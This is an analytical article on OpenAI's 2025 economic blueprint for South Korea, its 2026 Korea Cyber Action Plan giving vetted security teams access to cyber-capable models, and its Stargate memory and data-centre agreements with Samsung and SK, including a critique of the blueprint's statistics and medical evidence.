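# OpenAI's economic blueprint and cyber action plan for South Korea

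## What OpenAI announced in Seoul and when

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published an economic blueprint for South Korea on 23 October 2025 and announced the Korea Cyber Action Plan on 27 May 2026. The blueprint is a 27-page policy paper that advises the Korean government on how to gain from artificial intelligence. Under the cyber plan, OpenAI offers vetted Korean security teams AI models that find and repair weaknesses in software. Different executives presented the two, though some summaries mistakenly combine them and date both to May 2026. OpenAI also has agreements with Samsung, SK and the Korean government under Stargate, its programme for building AI data centres and securing the chips for them.

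### The press conference of 27 May 2026

OpenAI launched the cyber plan on a Wednesday morning at the JW Marriott Hotel in Seocho, a district of southern Seoul. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, was the speaker. Kwon worked as a software engineer and product manager before he practised law, and he now oversees OpenAI's policy, legal and social impact research teams, according to the speakers' page for OpenAI's *Future of AI*, an event about Korea. He is Korean American and, according to the Korean news site DigitalToday, one of the reasons for OpenAI's interest in the country. He went to Seoul in February 2025 to announce cooperation with the Korean internet company Kakao, and again that September to open OpenAI's Korean office.

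Financial News' *OpenAI to Provide South Korea With Its Latest AI Cybersecurity Framework* (2026) describes the plan's three parts. OpenAI briefs officials and demonstrates its newest cyber models to them, opens those models to ministries and public institutions, and extends the same access to large companies in key industries. Access comes through Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), which gives vetted security teams models with fewer restrictions on security work, and a separate version for governments, Government Trusted Access for Cyber (GTAC). South Korea and Japan became the first Asian countries in GTAC, after the United States and Canada. The Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA), the public body responsible for internet security, runs the Korean government's part.

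Kwon's case for the plan was that defenders should be first to have AI models' new cyber abilities. A model that can find and patch a flaw can also help someone exploit it, and he expects such abilities to spread quickly. BizHankook's *Why is OpenAI Launching a 'Cyber Defense Cooperation' with South Korea?*, the fullest account of the event, quotes him as saying that the latest cyber capabilities "should not remain in the hands of a few".

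When the announcement was made, the South Korean government had joined the programme, but its staff could not yet use the tools. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), OpenAI's main counterpart in the government, announced that it had secured access to OpenAI's latest models, as Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC* reported. But Kwon said, "We are pretty close to finalizing access for Korean government personnel," according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *OpenAI to expand Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to Korea*. DigitalToday also noted that Korean institutions still had to go through authorisation. In the private sector, TAC had already been running in Korea for about six weeks, and OpenAI now intended to widen it. Kwon said that OpenAI was talking to several large companies but did not name them.

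The day before, OpenAI had also signed memorandums of understanding (MoUs) with K-water, the state water company, on water disasters, and with the Korea Technology Finance Corporation (KOTEC) on a system for assessing technology. An MoU is a signed statement of intent, usually without binding obligations, and much of what OpenAI has agreed in Korea takes this form. Accounts differ on OpenAI's work with Korea's AI Safety Institute. DigitalToday's report on the press conference describes OpenAI as continuing its cooperation with the institute. By the ministry's account, which DigitalToday also carried, the ministry had asked for such a relationship and OpenAI had agreed to review the request. The ministry's account is more cautious and probably more reliable.

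Stargate, OpenAI's project with Samsung and SK, also came up only in answer to a question. Kwon said that discussions were productive and going smoothly, but reports of his answer include no site, size or opening date. By 9 September 2026, Kim Kyoung-hoon, who heads OpenAI's Korean office, was saying that the project was taking longer than the company had expected, as Ahn Se-jun (안세준, 2026) reported in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'* for the news site iNews24.

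### Sorting out the dates

The economic blueprint was seven months old when Kwon spoke. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presented it at a media briefing at The Plaza Hotel in Seoul on 23 October 2025, as Asia Business Daily reported in *OpenAI Presents 'AI Economic Blueprint' for Korea*. Lehane, who runs the company's dealings with governments, also signed the foreword. The title page of OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025) has the same date as the briefing.

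There is no sign that OpenAI issued a revised edition of its Korean blueprint in May 2026, although it does revise these papers. OpenAI (2025) called its blueprint for the United States "a living document" and added proposals on training workers about five weeks after publication. In June 2026, OpenAI's page for *AI in South Korea* still carried the October date and no notice of an update. To judge by the summary in MLex's *OpenAI launches Korea cyber action plan with expanded AI security access* (2026), the company's official statement of 27 May covered the cyber plan and some wider cooperation on climate disasters, public finance and start-ups. BizHankook, DigitalToday, Financial News, Korea JoongAng Daily and Asia Business Daily all reported on the event without mentioning an economic paper, and it is unlikely that all five overlooked new proposals for the national economy.

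The confusion is understandable. Kwon presented a security announcement in economic terms. He described AI as entering a third phase, in which it becomes part of the economy's core infrastructure, and praised Korea as a "full-stack economy" that has everything from chip makers to start-ups. A month earlier, OpenAI had published another cyber action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), written mainly for the United States, so two action plans and several blueprints were in circulation. Machine translation added to the confusion. BizHankook warns readers that software translated its English text. DigitalToday's English report puts the press conference on a Tuesday, and Financial News' *OpenAI, as a Korean partner, helps build cybersecurity systems* (2026) turns Trusted Access for Cyber into a nonexistent "Trust Anchor Certificate Program".

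The main events ran as follows.

| Date | Event | Who represented OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | Samsung and SK join Stargate; OpenAI signs an MoU with MSIT on data centres | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| 23 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes the economic blueprint | Chris Lehane, chief global affairs officer |
| 18 May 2026 | MSIT and OpenAI hold a workshop on AI security for Korean officials | Sasha Baker, head of national security policy |
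| 26 May 2026 | Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung meets OpenAI; MSIT formalises its part in GTAC | Jason Kwon |
| 27 May 2026 | OpenAI launches the Korea Cyber Action Plan at a press conference | Jason Kwon |

On 1 October, Altman met President Lee Jae Myung and the heads of Samsung and SK at the presidential office, and OpenAI (2025) announced the agreements on memory chips and data centres straight afterwards. The blueprint followed three weeks later and cites those agreements as an example of the partnerships it recommends.

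The May events had a different cause. Anthropic, an American competitor of OpenAI, had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. It shared the model with a limited group of organisations under the name Project Glasswing, which Korean officials had tried to join without success. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Introduces TAC Program to the Korean Government* gives the security threats associated with Mythos as the reason for the 18 May workshop, where Baker explained TAC and demonstrated what OpenAI's models could do.

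On 19 May, DigitalToday reported, the ministry was still discussing whether KISA or the AI Safety Institute should participate. By the time Kwon and Ryu met in western Seoul a week later, KISA had been chosen. Accounts differ slightly on who saw the demonstration. The ministry's list, which DigitalToday also printed, includes the National Intelligence Service, South Korea's spy agency. The list in reports of the press conference omits the service and adds the Ministry of the Interior and Safety. Neither list is presented as complete, so both may be right.

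### What the Korean government wants

Lee Jae Myung won the presidency in June 2025 with AI near the centre of his economic programme. His government's stated aim is to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. There is no agreed way to rank countries in AI, but the blueprint cites two indexes that put Korea outside the top three. A Stanford University index ranked it seventh of 36 countries in 2024, and an International Monetary Fund index of AI readiness ranked it fifteenth in 2023.

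Before the election, Lee's party spoke of a national AI fund of 100 trillion won. By the time of the blueprint, the government had pledged 150 trillion won of public and private investment toward this aim over its term, which OpenAI converts to more than 115 billion US dollars.

OpenAI began courting this government before it took office. On 26 May 2025, a year to the day before his meeting with Ryu, Kwon met the Democratic Party's committee on digital affairs in Seoul and told its members that the company wanted to help realise "AI by Korea, for Korea and of Korea", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI CSO promises support for Lee's AI initiatives* (2025). After the election, he promised support for the new president's plans.

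That phrase points to a difficulty for a foreign supplier. Much of Lee's programme concerns sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, data and computing a country controls itself. In the Korean government's version, domestic developers train competitive models on Korean data and run them on Korean infrastructure. OpenAI sells frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, and develops them in the United States. If sovereign AI meant using only Korean models, OpenAI would have little to offer. To address this, the blueprint proposes what it calls a dual-track strategy, in which Korea builds sovereign AI and also adopts foreign frontier models.

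### Why a company writes policy papers for governments

Korea was one of several countries for which OpenAI published such a paper. The first, for the United States, appeared on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office. In it, OpenAI called for national investment in data centres, chip factories and power plants, and for "AI economic zones" where developers could get permits faster, according to GZERO Media's summary. OpenAI said the paper set out a relationship with the US government and a starting point for working with allies. OpenAI and the consultancy Mandala Partners wrote an Australian blueprint, which came out in July 2025. OpenAI's *AI in Japan* (2025) appeared on 22 October, one day before the Korean paper.

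OpenAI's *AI in Australia* (2025) and the Korean blueprint share a good deal of text. Their forewords describe the company's purpose in nearly the same words, and both compare AI to electricity. But OpenAI ties its case to different national goals. It appeals to productivity in Australia, noting that this had become a priority there, and to exports, welfare and the place in the top three in Korea. This is sensible lobbying, since a government is more likely to read a paper about its own plans.

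OpenAI has a business reason to work with governments. Frontier models need enormous amounts of computing, and governments influence where data centres can go, how much power they get, what data they may handle and whether public bodies may buy foreign AI. In May 2025 Kwon defended OpenAI's programme of partnerships with foreign governments under the slogan "Infrastructure is destiny". He argued that the programme would help countries determine their own future in AI, Fortune (2025) reported, adding that most of them could not afford to create a competitor. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. The argument applies less well to Korea, because it makes memory chips that other countries need and intends to build its own models.

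Critics of OpenAI's American blueprint thought it too plainly self-interested. In *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused the company of promoting its own business interests in cynical corporate language. The charge has some force in the Korean case too, because OpenAI advises Korea to work with frontier AI developers and is one of the few such companies. A Korean manufacturer may well gain from using the best model on the market, whoever recommends it, but the estimates of benefit that accompany OpenAI's advice need checking against independent sources.

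OpenAI is also a buyer in Korea. At the October briefing, Lehane discussed memory supply from Samsung and SK Hynix and possible data centres, and offered to advise the government on its planned National AI Computing Center if asked. OpenAI has since staffed its Seoul office for this kind of work. Its policy chief there, Ko Gi-seok, previously worked in the foreign ministry, the prime minister's office and the presidential office.

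## The economic blueprint of October 2025

OpenAI argues in the blueprint that South Korea already has most of what a leading AI power needs, but could lose much of the benefit by adopting AI too slowly. The paper describes the country's strengths and four obstacles, then makes recommendations for industry, healthcare and education, and ends with the dual-track strategy. Much of the advice is reasonable, but the figures and studies behind it are less reliable, and a few of the numbers are wrong.

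### Korea's strengths and the expected gain

OpenAI describes South Korea's economy as dependent on manufacturing and exports. Exports were almost half of GDP in 2024, and manufacturing was 27.6% of GDP in 2023, the second-highest share in the world after Ireland's. Korea also has dense telecommunications networks, some of the largest memory chip makers, and a health system with a single public insurer and widespread electronic records. But its economy grew only about 2% in 2024, and OpenAI presents AI as a way to raise growth.

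OpenAI's main supporting figure is a projection from the Bank of Korea. According to OpenAI, the bank projects that AI could raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by 3.2%, which "could boost GDP growth by 12.6% at most".

Economists from the bank and the International Monetary Fund set out the calculation in *Transforming the Future* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which models the economy as a collection of tasks. In the model, AI can replace people in some jobs, help people in others, and raise productivity across all jobs. AI replaces some labour in every scenario, but the scenarios differ in what else it does.

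| What AI does besides replacing some labour | Rise in productivity | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| Helps workers in other jobs | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Raises productivity in all jobs | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Both | 3.2% | 12.6% |

OpenAI took both of its figures from the last row, the most favorable scenario. It described the output figure as "at most" but didn't say that the productivity figure is also a maximum. It left out the low end of both ranges. The Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper, gave the full ranges in *AI Adoption, Which Jobs Become 'Winners'?*, with 1.1% to 3.2% for productivity and 4.2% to 12.6% for GDP.

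A more serious problem is that OpenAI describes a single rise in the level of output as a rise in GDP growth. It mentions growth of 2% in the next sentence, so a reader could easily think the economy would grow several times as fast as before. Chang and colleagues estimate only how much larger the economy would be once AI had taken effect. They give no date for the gain and call both its size and its timing uncertain. If the full 12.6% arrived evenly over the 27 years to 2050, it would add a little over 0.4 percentage points to growth each year. That would still be valuable, because they calculate that ageing alone would cut Korea's output by 16.5% between 2023 and 2050, and the best scenario would make up most of that loss.

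The same economists also used survey data from 2017 to 2022 to look for gains in Korean companies that already used AI. In their baseline regression, AI had no significant effect on a firm's productivity, although it was associated with higher profits. Productivity gains appeared only in larger and more mature firms. The data end just as ChatGPT was coming out, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do, but they give some reason to doubt that small companies will benefit as readily as OpenAI suggests.

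The Bank of Korea has more recently studied generative AI specifically. In August 2025, two months before the blueprint, it estimated that workers who used generative AI had cut their working hours by 3.8%, and that the potential productivity gain was at most 1.0%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *51.8% of Korean Workers Have Used Generative AI for Work*. OpenAI did not mention this estimate, which was newer and much smaller than the one it used, but which measures the effect of current use rather than the long-run potential.

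The bank examined the subject again in June 2026, using a survey of 5,512 workers from the previous year. It found zero correlation between the time they saved and the growth in the work they completed, according to Kim (2026), in *Bank of Korea report*, an article for The Herald Business. The bank attributed this to employers not reorganising work to use the spare time. Just over half of workers had used generative AI, but only 9.6% of companies had adopted AI as of 2024. Self-employed people, professionals and heavy users did become more productive. Another study, *AI Adoption, Regional Productivity, and Inflation*, found that the Korean industries and regions that used AI most did not have systematically stronger growth in output or labour productivity in 2023.

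These findings partly support OpenAI, which also argues that Korea lacks experience in using AI. But they suggest that companies find it harder to use a good model well than to get access to one.

### The window of opportunity

OpenAI argues for moving quickly, citing a forecast by the consultancy PwC that leaders in AI will emerge within a few years and could stay ahead for decades. In a survey by another consultancy, KPMG, 67% of corporate leaders expected AI to change their business fundamentally within two years. OpenAI also points to the United States, where 9.2% of businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2025. By comparison, online shopping there took 24 years to reach a 10% share.

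This is weak evidence that the window of opportunity is closing. PwC and KPMG sell advice on adopting new technology, and executives' expectations cannot show that latecomers lose permanently. The Bank of Korea's analysis suggests a slower process. General-purpose technologies often follow a J-curve, in which the benefits stay small until organisations change how they work. That is a reason to start learning early, but a much weaker reason to buy in a hurry.

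OpenAI then argues that other governments are securing access to frontier AI for their companies. Two of its examples are MoUs that OpenAI itself signed in July 2025, one with the Singapore Tourism Board to bring AI into the tourist industry and one with the British government. Singapore also subsidises Microsoft's AI tools for more than 1,000 small and medium-sized companies, which is probably the closest precedent for what OpenAI wants Korea to do.

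The British example gets the order of events wrong. OpenAI writes that the UK Council for Science and Technology advised the government to explore access to leading-edge technology for start-ups, and that this advice led to the MoU. According to the paper's footnotes, the advice dates from 21 August 2025, a month after the MoU. The title of the advice refers to a domestic industry for designing AI chips, so "leading-edge technology" may not have meant AI models.

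### Four obstacles and the proposed remedies

OpenAI identifies four things that hold Korea back. Companies, hospitals and schools are adopting AI too slowly to meet the pressures they face. Large firms and big cities have far better access to AI than small firms and rural areas. Organisations keep data in separate systems and incompatible formats, so nobody can combine the data. The rules are also inconsistent. Korea has passed more AI-related laws than any other country, according to OpenAI, but its requirements on matters such as data protection are scattered across many of them and change with each government's priorities.

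Most of the recommendations are a line or two long, and none include costs or deadlines. Several rely on the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a limited time. The table lists the main recommendations beside what OpenAI would gain from each, to test Zvi Mowshowitz's charge of self-interest.

| Field | What OpenAI recommends | What OpenAI would stand to gain |
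|---|---|---|
| Industry | More AI data centres and affordable computing, for example an "enterprise version of frontier AI" | Customers |
| Industry | Incentives for small firms to adopt lightweight generative AI, and guides to widely used tools | Customers, shared with rivals |
| Industry | Digital versions of non-sensitive public datasets for industries that need frontier technology | More uses for its products |
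| Healthcare | Training for medical staff on easily accessible frontier models | Customers |
| Healthcare | International standards developed inside sandboxes, and faster clinical adoption | Looser rules, at least during trials |
| Industry and healthcare | Clearer rules on consent and data sharing, with a sandbox that separates sensitive from non-sensitive data | Clearer and possibly looser rules |
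| Industry and healthcare | Shared data platforms and encryption standards for each sector | Little directly |
| Industry and healthcare | Definitions of advanced AI that match those used abroad | Lower compliance costs |
| Education | Pilot schools where students use an AI assistant free of charge | Customers |
| Education | MoUs between local governments and providers of frontier models | Customers |
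| Education | Better networks and hardware for rural schools, and AI learning spaces in libraries | Little directly |
| Education | An independent, bipartisan committee to certify AI tools for classrooms | Stricter checks, but steadier demand |

OpenAI's self-interest is easy to see in the blueprint. It recommends that local governments sign agreements with frontier AI providers, and there are so few of these that this comes close to recommending OpenAI itself. But the blueprint also proposes better school networks and an independent body with the power to reject OpenAI's products, which a company interested only in sales would be unlikely to do.

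The blueprint's recommendations don't cover competitive tendering or how to change supplier. A government that followed them would become a large buyer of AI, and would need to compare suppliers, negotiate prices and be able to switch. Elsewhere in the paper, OpenAI names overdependence as a risk but leaves the government to find a way to reduce it.

### Industry

OpenAI links its industrial advice to the government's target of $1 trillion in annual exports. Its examples involve very different kinds of AI. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC used specialised software for drawing patterns on chips to speed up part of its production process by up to 40 times, according to Nvidia, which sells the hardware. The Japanese shipping line Nippon Yusen is testing cargo ships that steer themselves. The examples nearest to OpenAI's own business are carmakers that use large language models, the type of AI behind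 ChatGPT. According to a review that OpenAI cites, Toyota and Honda reduced supply-chain costs by 15–20%, and Mercedes-Benz cut the cost of complying with regulations by 10–15%.

The forecast for smart factories, which use connected sensors, robots and software to run production, contradicts itself. OpenAI writes in one place that the global market for AI-enabled smart factories will grow by 15% a year and in another that it will grow by 10%. In both places the market rises from 154.9 billion dollars to 726.4 billion by 2030. Neither rate is remotely enough. Over five years the required annual growth is

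(726.4 ÷ 154.9)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 36%,

and even over six years it is about 29%.

OpenAI's source is the market research company Grand View Research. The company's *Smart Factory Market* puts the market at 154.89 billion dollars in 2024 and projects 272.64 billion by 2030, which fits growth of 10% a year. The summary of its *Smart Factory Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* gives the same total for 2030. OpenAI's figure is probably a copying error, since dropping the first digit of 272.64 and moving the decimal point one place gives 726.4. That is more than two and a half times too large. Grand View Research's forecast also covers sensors, industrial robots and control systems of every kind, not just AI.

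The currency conversions contain a smaller inconsistency. OpenAI equates the government's pledge of 150 trillion won with more than $115 billion, but at the rate it uses for a small health project elsewhere in the paper, the pledge would be worth only about $100 billion.

For small and medium-sized companies, OpenAI proposes an AI assistant to help with routine paperwork on regulations, exports and tax, which takes up time in firms that cannot afford specialists. This proposal is more modest and more convincing. Language models suit this kind of work, and a government could measure the hours saved fairly easily. It would also have to check whether firms used those hours productively, since the Bank of Korea found that most workers' time savings did not turn into extra output.

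### Healthcare

The health chapter begins with ageing. OpenAI writes that people aged 65 and over "are projected to make up 24.4%" of the population by 2024, although the paper dates from October 2025. The figure is about five percentage points too high. Statistics Korea, the national statistics office, counted 9.94 million people of that age in 2024, or 19.2% of the population, The Korea Times (2024) reported. The World Bank's estimate in FRED's *Population ages 65 and above for the Republic of Korea* is 19.3%. The share in the government's register of residents is slightly higher, reaching 20% in late December 2024, according to The Korea Times (2024), and 21.21% for 2025, according to The Korea Times (2026).

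Korea should reach 24.4% around the end of the decade, since Statistics Korea projects 25.3% for 2030. OpenAI may have used a figure for the wrong year. The general point still holds, because the population is ageing very fast and Koreans already visit clinics three times as often as the OECD average.

OpenAI also claims that the public is ready for medical AI, and cites a survey in which 70.6% of Koreans were satisfied with AI-enabled health services. The survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A few pages later, the paper lists low acceptance of AI in medical institutions as a problem.

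Two studies support the claim that frontier models can help doctors. In the first, Rao and colleagues gave ChatGPT 36 written cases from a published clinical manual and asked for possible diagnoses, tests, a final diagnosis and a treatment plan. OpenAI reports that the answers were about 72% accurate overall and 76.9% accurate on final diagnoses. The study appeared in 2023, so the model was long out of date by the time of the blueprint, and newer ones would probably do better. But written cases are a limited test of any model, because they supply the relevant facts that a doctor would have to get from the patient. OpenAI also gives no score for doctors on the same cases, which makes the 72% hard to interpret.

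The second study took place in real primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the clinician's notes in the background during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible safety problem, and the clinician must read the advice before continuing but doesn't have to follow it.

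*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians would get the tool. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. OpenAI repeats the claim that this equals 22,000 fewer diagnostic errors a year, which is an extrapolation to all of Penda's visits.

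The study was careful, with random assignment and blinded raters, but it has limits that the blueprint leaves out. The raters judged written records, not patients, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes more than better care. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and Korom and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis, and seven of the 18 authors worked there.

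A later trial in the same network tested patients' outcomes more directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher).

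The trial confirmed part of the earlier result. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits judged the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans better with AI. They also rated about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit to patients is unlikely but a small one remains possible. Treatment failure was rarer than they had expected, which made small effects hard to detect. Penda's standards were also already high for the region, so a weaker clinic might gain more.

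The trial came out in June 2026, so OpenAI could not have cited it in the blueprint, but the Penda figures now need to be read alongside it. They are good evidence that AI improves records and documented decisions, but there is still no good evidence that patients recover more often.

OpenAI's proposal for Korean hospitals is fairly cautious and fits this evidence. It would begin with AI tools that support clinicians, documentation and administration, test them in sandboxes, and expand their use only where they meet safety standards. People would remain in charge throughout. Korea had already begun some of this work. Its drug regulator issued guidelines on generative AI in medical devices in January 2025, and Asan Medical Center introduced a system in April that turns conversations between staff and patients into medical records.

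In the first month of the Penda study, clinicians with AI Consult left serious alerts unresolved almost as often as clinicians who could not see the alerts. The rate fell substantially only after Penda appointed champions in each clinic, coached staff individually and showed them how they compared with colleagues. OpenAI recommends training and pilot programmes, but Penda's experience suggests that Korean hospitals would have to put considerable management effort into them.

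### Education and the withdrawn textbooks

OpenAI hopes AI can narrow the gap between city and countryside. Among high school students who had private tutoring in 2024, those in Seoul spent nearly twice as much as those in rural areas. AI tutors could give rural pupils some of the individual help that richer families buy, and teachers could use AI for part of their paperwork.

The supporting evidence is weak. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT Edu, its version for universities, had proved its value at California State University "in just two years after its launch". It had announced that rollout in February 2025, eight months before the blueprint. OpenAI lists what students and staff can now do with the product, but gives no learning results. Its other example is a mathematics tutor that the technology company Cognizant built with OpenAI's models and tried out on 5,000 students. The tutor was rated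 85% accurate, and 90% of students were satisfied with its accuracy. Both figures come from a supplier's own account, and neither measures learning.

Korea piloted digital textbooks with built-in AI, which were supposed to adapt lessons to each pupil, but downgraded them to supplementary material in August 2025. OpenAI attributes this to limited use and uncertain policy, but the press reports in its footnotes are more critical. At most schools, fewer than 10% of users logged in on an average day. A survey of 27,000 people after three months of use found the textbooks lacking in effect. By June, Lee's new administration had marked them for removal.

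OpenAI concludes from this that schools need protection from political change. It proposes the certification committee and a national platform for AI learning materials that would survive a change of government. These measures would address only one of the causes. If few pupils opened the textbooks and many users found them ineffective, a stable policy might have kept a poor product in schools for longer. The committee would help most if it required evidence of learning before certifying anything, a condition OpenAI does not mention.

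The textbook decision came before the blueprint, so it cannot have been a response to that document. By then OpenAI had one Korean education project of its own, a memorandum of understanding with Seoul National University to create an "AI Native Campus" where students would have personal AI tutors.

### Data rules and the AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's first major law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, the government signed it the following month, and it came into force in January 2026. It sets a general framework for promoting the industry while maintaining public trust, and leaves much of the detail to guidelines.

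OpenAI argued that the Act's success would depend on the guidelines, and that definitions of advanced AI should match those in other countries so that companies could plan across borders. It did not ask Korea to repeal or postpone the Act. The request for matching definitions is fair in principle, because a developer that sells one model in dozens of countries has to classify it under each country's law, and a Korean company exporting AI would face the same work abroad.

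The paper's examples of good practice abroad lean towards fewer rules. OpenAI cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, with its broad deregulation, as an example of how to modernise the law. It quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry. It also presents Singapore as a model, for its open data and its apparently voluntary 2019 governance framework. OpenAI cites no country as an example of useful restrictions on AI.

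OpenAI wants ministries to open more non-sensitive public datasets and to explain exactly when a company may use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other identifiers. It also wants hospitals to adopt common formats so that researchers can combine their records. Open, well-organised data would help Korean developers at least as much as foreign ones, whether or not Korea buys anything from OpenAI.

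The government had already agreed with the ruling party in August 2025 to open more public data and remove unnecessary regulation of AI. OpenAI describes these plans and then writes, "This reflects our proposed dual-track strategy". That wording flatters OpenAI, because the government had agreed on the plans two months before OpenAI published its proposal. The timetable for the AI Basic Act was set even earlier, when the law was signed. There is no evidence that the blueprint changed Korean policy on either matter.

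### The dual-track strategy

The paper's main proposal is that Korea build its own AI and adopt foreign frontier models at the same time. OpenAI suggests starting adoption in healthcare, education and support for small companies, then expanding over time. Korea would use its own technology for national security.

OpenAI's best argument for this is that foreign companies are improving their models quickly, so a Korean manufacturer that waits for an equally good domestic model may lose orders to competitors that don't wait. Insisting on Korean AI would then hurt the export industries that the government most wants to protect. OpenAI also argues that Korea can train strong models but has relatively little experience running them in companies and public services outside the big conglomerates, and that research skill can't replace this experience.

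At the Seoul briefing, Chris Lehane said that Korea had spent 75 years building up its domestic market and its exports together and could do the same with AI, Asia Business Daily reported. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI calls "speed to safe deployment" the decisive factor.

OpenAI says the two tracks help each other through what it calls positive spillovers, though this is harder to establish. It describes three in detail. Through data centres built with foreign partners, Korean engineers could learn to manage power, costs and software on a very large scale. Companies could learn how OpenAI releases products, with standard tests, gradual rollouts and a way to reverse changes that go wrong. Joint trials in sandboxes could improve methods for sharing data safely. OpenAI also promises a spillover in cost management but never explains it separately.

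This is partly plausible, because an engineer who has learned to test and monitor one model can apply most of that skill to another, including a Korean one. But the paper's evidence concerns OpenAI's size and methods, not what its partners learned. The paper describes an American data centre project with about 400,000 Nvidia processors, which shows that OpenAI and its partners can plan infrastructure on that scale. It cites OpenAI's guide for developers as evidence on deployment. The Korean chip agreements, with their target of 900,000 wafer starts a month, should create demand for memory, but nobody would learn to build a language model from them alone. OpenAI gives no example of a country whose own AI models became more competitive because its companies had adopted foreign ones.

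The two tracks can also compete. Once a hospital or small company subscribes to OpenAI, a Korean developer has to win it back. Domestic developers need revenue from customers to fund their next model and feedback to learn where the current one fails. The early, high-volume uses that OpenAI wants for foreign models would supply both. The government could limit the damage by reserving some contracts for Korean models or by requiring systems that work with several suppliers. OpenAI's description of the dual-track strategy would fit a version with or without such terms.

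The blueprint ends with its most distant prospect, an "AI nation package" that Korea could sell to other countries. It would combine technology, financing and policy advice, as Korea already does when it exports nuclear power plants and smart cities. OpenAI devotes a single paragraph to the idea and does not name a potential buyer or say whose models the package would contain. The plan would depend on the success of the sovereign track if the models were Korean, while using OpenAI's would mean that Korea was building and financing projects abroad around an American company's product.

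## Stargate cooperation with Samsung and SK

OpenAI suggests in the blueprint that Korean engineers will learn from large data centres built with foreign partners. On 1 October 2025 it signed preliminary agreements with Samsung, SK and the Korean government on memory chips for its data centres worldwide and on new data centres in Korea. By December 2026, memory had become so scarce that Samsung and SK hynix had customers for nearly everything they could make. OpenAI had still not announced a site for a Korean data centre, while three Korean groups had started building their own data centres.

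### What each party agreed

Samsung and SK are groups of companies, and OpenAI dealt with several in each. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make memory chips, including DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer. They also make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed next to an AI processor. SK Telecom is a mobile operator, Samsung SDS runs computing services for businesses, Samsung C&T is in construction and trade, and Samsung Heavy Industries builds ships.

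The table follows the statements that OpenAI, SK Group (2025) and Samsung (2025) issued on the day.

| Party | What it agreed with OpenAI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | To help supply memory for Stargate | Letter of intent |
| SK hynix | To supply HBM, in amounts to be settled later | Letter of intent |
| SK Telecom | To work together on a data centre in southwestern Korea | MoU |
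| Samsung SDS | To help design, build and run data centres, and to resell OpenAI's services to Korean companies | Letter of intent and a reseller agreement |
| Samsung C&T and Samsung Heavy Industries | To develop floating data centres and explore floating power plants | Letter of intent |
| Ministry of Science and ICT | To evaluate sites for data centres outside the Seoul region | MoU |

The companies announced no prices, delivery dates or penalties for withdrawing. A letter of intent is much like an MoU, and either can contain binding clauses on matters such as confidentiality. Nothing in the public statements suggests that Samsung or SK hynix had to deliver any memory, or that OpenAI had to buy any.

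Samsung SDS's reseller agreement came closest to an ordinary contract. In October, Samsung described it as already signed. But in December, Kim Kyoung-hoon, the head of OpenAI's Korean office, still expected the final contract later that month, according to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI's Stargate Project moves ahead with Samsung and SK in South Korea*.

The ministry's MoU was broader than OpenAI described. According to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK*, it also covered the use of AI in public services and a role for Korean companies in OpenAI's data centres abroad. The condition on location suited the government, which wanted investment and jobs outside the capital.

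Floating data centres were the most experimental part of the package. Samsung argued that they cost less to cool and need no building land, which is scarce in South Korea, but acknowledged that their technical complexity had kept them from being widely used. Neither Samsung nor OpenAI gave a size, location or date for one.

### Why AI needs so much memory

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which a processor reads from memory whenever the model produces text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest design, it uses all its weights for every token.

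Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each. The processor then has to read 100 gigabytes for each token, so a single user would get one token a second with memory that delivers 100 gigabytes a second, and 50 with memory that delivers 5,000. A modern AI processor can do the arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers, so with ordinary memory it would be idle most of the time.

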